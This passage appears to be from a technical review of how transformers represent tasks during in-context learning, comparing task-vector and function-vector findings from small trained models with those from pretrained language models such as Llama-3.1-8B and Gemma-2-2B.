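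A low $R^2$ is weak evidence by itself. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a plane captures on average only 2/128, or 1.6%, of a random vector's squared length. Yan and colleagues checked this by comparing the directions that matter for new tasks with random subspaces. Those directions began inside the task-vector subspace, and training separated them from it until they overlapped with it about as much as random directions would.

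$R^2$ can also fall while the part of a hidden state inside the plane stays the same. If a state has length 1 within the plane and length 1 outside it, $R^2$ is 50%. If the length outside grows to 7, $R^2$ drops to 2%. We have to change the hidden states to find out whether predictions for new tasks still depend on the plane.

### Removing one subspace at a time

For the frequent tasks, the subspace to remove is the plane of their task vectors. For new tasks, Yan and colleagues searched the directions orthogonal to that plane for a small subspace whose removal did the most damage on held-out sequences from rare tasks. If $P$ projects onto one of these subspaces, the intervention is

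$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma P h$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ deletes the component, and a larger value, as in the orthogonal subspace, reverses its sign. The damage is measured as a percentage of what the model gains from the context. At 100%, the model does no better than it would without context, and above 100% it does worse.

| Loss increase, middle layers | Dice | Markov chains | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
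| Task-vector subspace removed: frequent tasks | 211.1% | 132.0% | 83.6% |
| Task-vector subspace removed: new tasks | 12.1% | 13.1% | −1.0% |
| Orthogonal subspace removed: frequent tasks | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Orthogonal subspace removed: new tasks | 95.8% | 99.6% | 85.4% |
| Random orthogonal directions removed | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

Psychologists call such a pattern a double dissociation, because each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. This rules out one kind of task just being more fragile. The separation holds through the middle layers and disappears in the last ones, where both kinds of task contribute to the same output. Yan and colleagues also found this separation in Markov chains whose next token depends on up to ten earlier ones.

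The random control consists of five sets of random directions, each with as many dimensions as the subspace the search found. It shows that removing a few arbitrary directions does little harm. But hidden states probably vary much less along random directions than along the ones the search selected, so removing random directions changes the hidden states less. Directions with equally large variation would make a stricter comparison. The small effect on frequent tasks is more convincing, because that test removed the same directions from the same model.

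### A task vector or a set of counts?

Yan and colleagues report that a linear readout can recover statistics of the context from the second subspace: the face frequencies for dice, the ridge solution for regression and the transition frequencies for Markov chains. These statistics describe the task more accurately as the sequence grows. A hidden state that holds them contains a task vector, in the broad sense of a vector that encodes the task, even for a die that wasn't in the training data. The model has to compute this vector from the tokens, whereas the vector of a known task is one of a fixed set of corners.

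Removing the subspace shows that its contents are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. Hendel and colleagues' injection test would be stronger. One could insert the component from one new die's sequence into another's and check whether the predictions follow the first die. Yan and colleagues moved states between known tasks in this way, but they report only removal for the second subspace.

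Even this test would leave some doubt for dice, because the frequencies of the faces are almost the same as the prediction for the next roll, so a subspace that held only the prediction would pass. Markov chains could settle the question. To predict what follows state 3, a model needs only the transitions out of state 3, which it can find by looking up earlier occurrences of that state, as Gibson and colleagues' models did when trained on many chains. If the hidden state at that moment also held the transitions out of state 4, it would contain a summary of the whole chain. If not, the model would be predicting directly, and the second subspace would hold the prediction from the current state instead of a task vector.

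Whether a model retrieves a known task or learns a new one also affects how many dimensions its task representation needs. Retrieval among $K$ tasks takes at most $K - 1$ dimensions, however complicated the tasks are, so the plane in these experiments reflects the choice of three frequent tasks. Learning a new task takes as many dimensions as there are numbers needed to describe it. A chain with six states needs 30, or five if the model keeps only the transitions out of the current state. With 1,024 dice, counting faces takes far fewer dimensions than representing a posterior over the dice. Retrieval takes fewer when there are only a few complicated tasks. For example, a model trained on three regression tasks with 100 weights each could retrieve them with two dimensions, but it would have to estimate all 100 weights to learn a new one.

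## How well do these accounts match pretrained language models?

Most of the theories above describe the whole hidden state at one position. Much of the evidence from language models concerns function vectors instead, which contain the outputs of only a few attention heads. If we add up the layer updates, the hidden state after layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell \le L}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}\Big)$$

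and a function vector keeps just some of the terms $a_{\ell j}$. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, build it from 20 of the 208 heads.

A finding about one therefore may not apply to the other. Demonstrations might contribute additively to the selected heads, while the feed-forward networks make the result non-additive. Or the hidden states for two tasks might differ mainly because of heads that the function vector leaves out.

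### Token, layer and number of prompts

| | Small models | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Token that holds the vector | answers, in prompts without arrows (Yang and colleagues); arrows (Dong and colleagues) | the arrow, colon or tab before the missing answer |
| Layer | the first, in linear attention; usually a middle one, with softmax | a middle one, such as 13 or 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |
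| Prompts in the average | 50 for regression (Yang and colleagues); one in linear attention | one (Hendel and colleagues, Wang and colleagues); 100 (Todd and colleagues) |

The disagreement about the token probably comes from the training data, because arrows and colons carry information in ordinary text, but Yang and colleagues suggested that these tokens carry none in their own prompts. The linear model puts its vector at the arrow, but overwriting the arrow works in that model only because a separate end token holds the query. Language models have no such token, which counts against the linear theory as an explanation of injection.

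The layer where the task vector appears is a weak test of these theories. They imply that the model reads the demonstrations, then holds the vector, and then computes the answer, and almost any middle layer fits that order.

The number of prompts looks like the most serious mismatch, since Yang and colleagues' regression vector performed at chance when it came from one prompt. Differences between the tasks can explain much of this. For a familiar word task, the vector only has to identify a mapping that the weights already contain, and the answer is correct as long as the right token scores highest. A regression vector has to encode six numbers, and any error in them changes the prediction. The language-model result is also a little inflated, because Wang and colleagues inject each vector at many layers and strengths and keep the best accuracy.

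### Separable tasks and accuracy

Han et al. tested whether language models perform better on tasks that their hidden states separate more clearly. They used two families of six tasks. In one, the model receives a sentence and must return its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the other, it combines two five-digit binary numbers with an operator such as AND or XOR. Inputs look alike within a family, so clusters in the hidden states can't come from the inputs alone. Each family also has a "null" task with random answers.

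Han et al. ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations. Task decodability, their nearest-neighbour score, peaked at layer 15 for the sentence tasks and layer 13 for the binary-number tasks. The noun, pronoun, AND and OR tasks formed clear clusters once the prompt had enough demonstrations, while the adjective, preposition, XOR and XNOR tasks overlapped with the null task. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and the same correlation appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

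The binary tasks have a confound, because the operators differ in how often they output 1. For random digits, AND and NOR output 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR and XNOR half the time, as do the null task's random answers. The clusters might therefore partly reflect how many 1s the answers contain. Accuracy also depends on this frequency. Always answering 00000 would be right for 24% of AND problems, but any fixed answer would be right for only about 3% of XOR problems. Some correlation between decodability and accuracy would therefore appear even if the model never worked out the operator. The sentence tasks are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

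Han et al. also patched in the average hidden state for either the right task or the null task at the layers with the highest decodability. For clearly separated tasks such as nouns and AND, the right average raised accuracy by up to about 14% and the null average lowered it by up to about 15%. For the overlapping tasks, the gain was about 2% and the drop about 6%. This is causal evidence that the later layers use something in these states, but it is weaker than evidence from an injection test because the demonstrations stayed in the prompt.

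Their last experiments improved the model in different ways:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentences: decodability | Sentences: accuracy | Binary: decodability | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

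Han et al. conclude that performance improves because encoding improves. The first two rows support this, although the early layers might also have learned part of the computation. The other rows complicate this conclusion. Fine-tuning the last 10 layers can't affect decodability, which Han et al. measure earlier in the network, yet it raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points. Naming the task gave the highest decodability on sentences but only half the accuracy of fine-tuning the early layers.

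Part of that last result may be an artefact. When the prompt named the operator, decodability was high even in the first layers, and Han et al. warn that the score may reflect differences in the input. Still, the table fits the general division into encoding and decoding better than it fits the claim that encoding is the main limit. As in Mittal and colleagues' small models, a network can have the right task information and still fail to use it.

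Han et al. found a similar correlation in Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, so the correlation can't be specific evidence for any account of how attention writes the vector. They also followed OLMo-7B through its training and found that decodability and accuracy rose together gradually, whereas error in their small model fell in sudden drops. This difference doesn't contradict the theory, because a language model learns many tasks at different times, and the main curves average over tasks, which would smooth out sudden changes in any one of them.

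### Triangles in language models

Yan and colleagues looked for their geometry in every layer of 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including antonyms and English-to-French translation, as stand-ins for tasks from the training data. To create unfamiliar tasks, they applied an unnatural transformation to either the input word or the answer.

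As the number of demonstrations grew, the hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching corner of the triangle, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the task-vector subspace. Yan and colleagues report this pattern in all the models except Gemma-3-4B, and the fit was best in the middle layers.

This result is impressively broad, but both parts of it have simpler explanations. A corner is the average state for a task, so long prompts for that task should end up near it if they resemble one another at all. Near-orthogonality is even weaker evidence here than in the small models, because language models have many more dimensions. The altered tasks count as task learning only if the models also solve them and the relevant hidden states affect the answers. Yan and colleagues tested whether hidden states affect the answers by removing subspaces in their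 small models, but they did not run this test in the language models.

Yan and colleagues also studied personas, using data from Eric Bigelow and colleagues. Each prompt lists $N$ statements by one of three personas and ends with a cue for another statement. Yan and colleagues fitted the hidden state at the cue in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a combination of three persona vectors, with weights that sum to 1. As $N$ rose from 0 to 128, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They found the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

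A belief that strengthens with evidence would behave this way, but so would other rules. With no statements, the prompt is the same for every persona, so the weights have little reason to favour one of them. For the rest of the curve, the formula

$$\frac13 + \frac23\cdot\frac{N}{N+10}$$

also goes from 1/3 to 0.95 at $N = 128$, although it ignores what the statements say. Without an exact posterior, we can't check the points in between. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from language models observational and leave causal tests, such as steering with the persona vectors, to future work.

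### Do demonstrations contribute separately?

Wang and colleagues examined how a single prompt produces its function vector. To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other demonstrations and extracted the vector $v_i$ that remained. They then fitted the vector of the full prompt as

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across many prompts. The average cosine similarity between the fitted and the actual vector was at least 0.925, and $R^2$ was at least 0.875. When they injected the fitted vector into prompts with only a query, it recovered most of the accuracy of the actual one. The study covered six models from 1 to 27 billion parameters and prompts with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. A smaller check with 20 gave similar results.

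Some of this follows from how attention works. If a head's attention to demonstration $i$ is $p_i$ and the average value it reads there is $u_i$, the demonstrations add $\sum_i p_i u_i$ to the head's output. But the softmax makes each $p_i$ depend on the whole prompt, and blocking attention also changes the later computation at the last token. As Wang and colleagues point out, the same weights were therefore not guaranteed to work for every prompt.

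A good fit still doesn't tell us what each demonstration contributes. Suppose that

$$v_i = c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the same for every demonstration of the task and $e_i$ depends on the particular words. If $c$ is much larger than $e_i$, then any weights with the right total will fit well. Dong and colleagues' theory is about $e_i$, since it has the vector contain the demonstrated inputs and answers themselves. In Bu and colleagues' theory, by contrast, every demonstration supplies nearly the same concept vector, which corresponds to $c$. Both predict addition.

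Todd and colleagues' vectors still work after averaging over 100 prompts, which is evidence for a large $c$. Wang and colleagues compared their fit with controls that used mismatched or orthogonalised vectors, and the real vectors fit better. Another useful control would be to fit the full vector with just one $v_i$, which would show how much the other demonstrations add.

Additivity also seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that hidden states follow the posterior. Suppose two tasks, A and B, are initially equally likely, and each of two demonstrations favours A by 4 to 1. Each demonstration alone gives A a probability of 0.8, and any average of the two is still 0.8, but together they should give A a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Additive function vectors could still be compatible with hidden states that follow the posterior if the heads add up evidence and later layers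 turn the total into probabilities. Nobody has tested whether language models do this.

### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

The weights $w_i$ are only averages over prompts, and attention to demonstrations within a prompt depends on their content. Wang and colleagues mixed demonstrations such as "let → let", which fits both copying and the past tense, with others such as "make → made", which fits only the past tense. In one experiment, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous, and these received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations. When the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, this share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give. With five demonstrations, the heads attended disproportionately to the unambiguous ones even when attention between demonstrations was blocked.

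This shift is consistent with Bayesian inference. "Let → let" fits copying and the past tense equally well, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. But softmax attention computes a weighted average, so uninformative demonstrations like this one dilute the informative ones unless the uninformative ones receive less weight.

This interaction could help by changing where the heads attend, through queries and keys, or what information they collect, through values. Wang and colleagues then separated these effects by combining queries and keys from one run with values from the other and injecting the resulting function vectors. Changing where the heads attend usually helped more, and more consistently.

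In Dong and colleagues' linear theory, a demonstration's weight in the task vector depends only on its position. The attention shift is evidence against the theory as a description of language models, though not necessarily as a description of regression, where no demonstration is ambiguous in this way and random inputs are about equally informative on average.

The results also fit poorly with direct prediction, in which attention depends on how closely a demonstration's input matches the query. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations with unrelated ones damaged the function vector more than replacing the query did. Changing the query mainly affected how much total attention the demonstrations received. Capitalisation was an exception. Ordinary tasks varied, and the country-to-capital task depended more on the query. Wang and colleagues argue that regression theories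 fail to explain this behaviour because they use continuous tasks and simplified attention. They propose a model with discrete tasks, softmax attention and feed-forward layers. In this model, the function vector is a sum of contributions from single examples, and informative examples contribute more.

Dong and colleagues found some evidence for their positional weights in a language model by changing one demonstration at a time and measuring how far the extracted task vector moved. Later demonstrations had more effect, and the decline towards earlier ones was close to the curve from their theory with dropout and causal attention. However, a general preference for recent tokens would also produce a decline. Wang and colleagues found such a preference in the function-vector heads, but on ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, interaction between the demonstrations shifted attention back towards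 the earlier ones. The linear theory does not model this interaction.

The saliency maps described earlier are similarly loose evidence. They suggest that the language model joins inputs to answers in one layer and gathers the resulting pairs at the last arrow in a later layer, whereas the linear model does both in its first layer. At best, the maps show the same algorithm spread over more layers.

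### Subtracting what a head usually does

Todd and colleagues' method finds the important heads by patching each one separately. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a cheaper method. From a large body of text, they estimate what each head would add at a given token if it used only average attention and average values. They call this the head's mean field. For prompts that end in a colon, a head's contribution to the task vector is then

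$$r = \mathbb{E}[z] - \hat z$$

where $z$ is the head's output at the final colon of a task prompt and $\hat z$ is the mean-field estimate for a colon. They select the heads with the longest $r$, which takes one forward pass per prompt and no patching.

The two methods differ both in which heads they select and in whether they subtract $\hat z$, so Adler and colleagues tried all four combinations. This table gives accuracy in Gemma-2-2B on 120 queries per task without demonstrations:

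| Task | Heads from patching, plain outputs | Heads from patching, $\hat z$ subtracted | Heads with the longest $r$, plain outputs | Heads with the longest $r$, $\hat z$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
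| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Adler and colleagues describe the new way of selecting heads as comparable to patching. That is fair for GPT-J, where the methods tied, but in Gemma the new method failed completely on capitals and currencies. Subtracting the mean field helped the heads selected by patching on five of the six tasks and never helped the other heads. This suggests that the useful heads also write something largely unrelated to the task at every colon. Yan and colleagues' definition of a task vector also removes such a shared part by subtracting the average over tasks.

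In Gemma, the ten heads selected by patching and the ten selected by the mean-field method had only two or three in common. Patching selected heads in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field method selected heads in layers 6 to 9, yet both sets could produce an accurate vector for the past-tense task. A language model can therefore carry usable information about one task in several places. Small models with two or three layers have little room for this, so the difference doesn't refute the theories built on them. But finding a good vector at one layer doesn't rule out others elsewhere.

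### A vector that gives the category

The results so far concern how the model forms the task vector. An experiment with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) gives evidence about how later layers use it. When Adler and colleagues subtracted the mean field from the vector for capitals and injected the result, the model named a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the correct one.

In terms of Bu and colleagues' theory, GPT-2 small seems to receive the concept "capital" but fails to combine it with the query. This shows that a vector can encode the kind of answer without making the model perform the task. It doesn't refute the theory, because the model's embeddings may lack the geometry that the theory assumes. Merullo and colleagues' tests of vector addition succeeded in the larger GPT-2 Medium, which may be because of the model's size or because they took their vector from a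 different part of the network.

Adler and colleagues converted the same vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, which allows a rough check of whether the vector contains the demonstrated answers. Capitals from the prompts had a median rank of 9, and capitals that appeared in neither the prompts nor the test had a median rank of 34, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words. Dong and colleagues' theory would predict that the demonstrated capitals rank higher, but their lead is small, and most of the vector's effect extends to capitals in general. The two accounts could be compatible if capitals have similar word embeddings, because the sum of a few would then point towards all the others.

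This also bears on the joined tasks that Dong and colleagues used as evidence against a single vector. Swapping letter case produces both uppercase and lowercase answers, so a vector that only favours one category would fail at this task even without any limit on rank.

### Language-model methods on regression transformers

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025), Saglam and colleagues found that extraction methods made for language models often fail on transformers trained on regression.

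One likely reason is that regression is more sensitive to the scale of the injected vector. If the vector is 20% too weak, a language model may still give the right word the highest score, but a model that multiplies the vector by the query will make every answer 20% too small. Methods that pick a few heads and add their outputs with equal weight don't guarantee the right scale. A regression transformer may also spread the task over several layers or predict directly, as Yang and colleagues suspected for their deeper models.

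Failure to extract a task vector from a regression transformer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the task. It more strongly suggests that these models are imperfect substitutes for language models, at least for studying where the vector is and how to extract it. Small models trained on discrete tasks, such as a limited set of Markov chains, are probably closer substitutes.

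### Model sizes

| Study | Parameters | Change to the hidden states of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | 2.8 to 30 billion | replaced one with a task vector |
| Todd and colleagues | 6 to 70 billion | added a function vector |
| Dong and colleagues | 7 to 13 billion | injected one or several task vectors |
| Han et al. | 2 to 70 billion | patched in averages, in the 8-billion model |
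| Yan and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | none |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 27 billion | added function vectors from single prompts |
| Adler and colleagues | 0.1 to 6 billion | added function vectors from two methods |

All of these are open models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues tested models with up to 176 billion, but only for vector addition. The most specific theories have the least evidence. Injecting a task vector works in models of many sizes, but this mainly shows that a usable vector exists. Yan and colleagues' strictest test was to steer a small model to a chosen mixture of tasks, and no one has done an equivalent test on a language model of any size.
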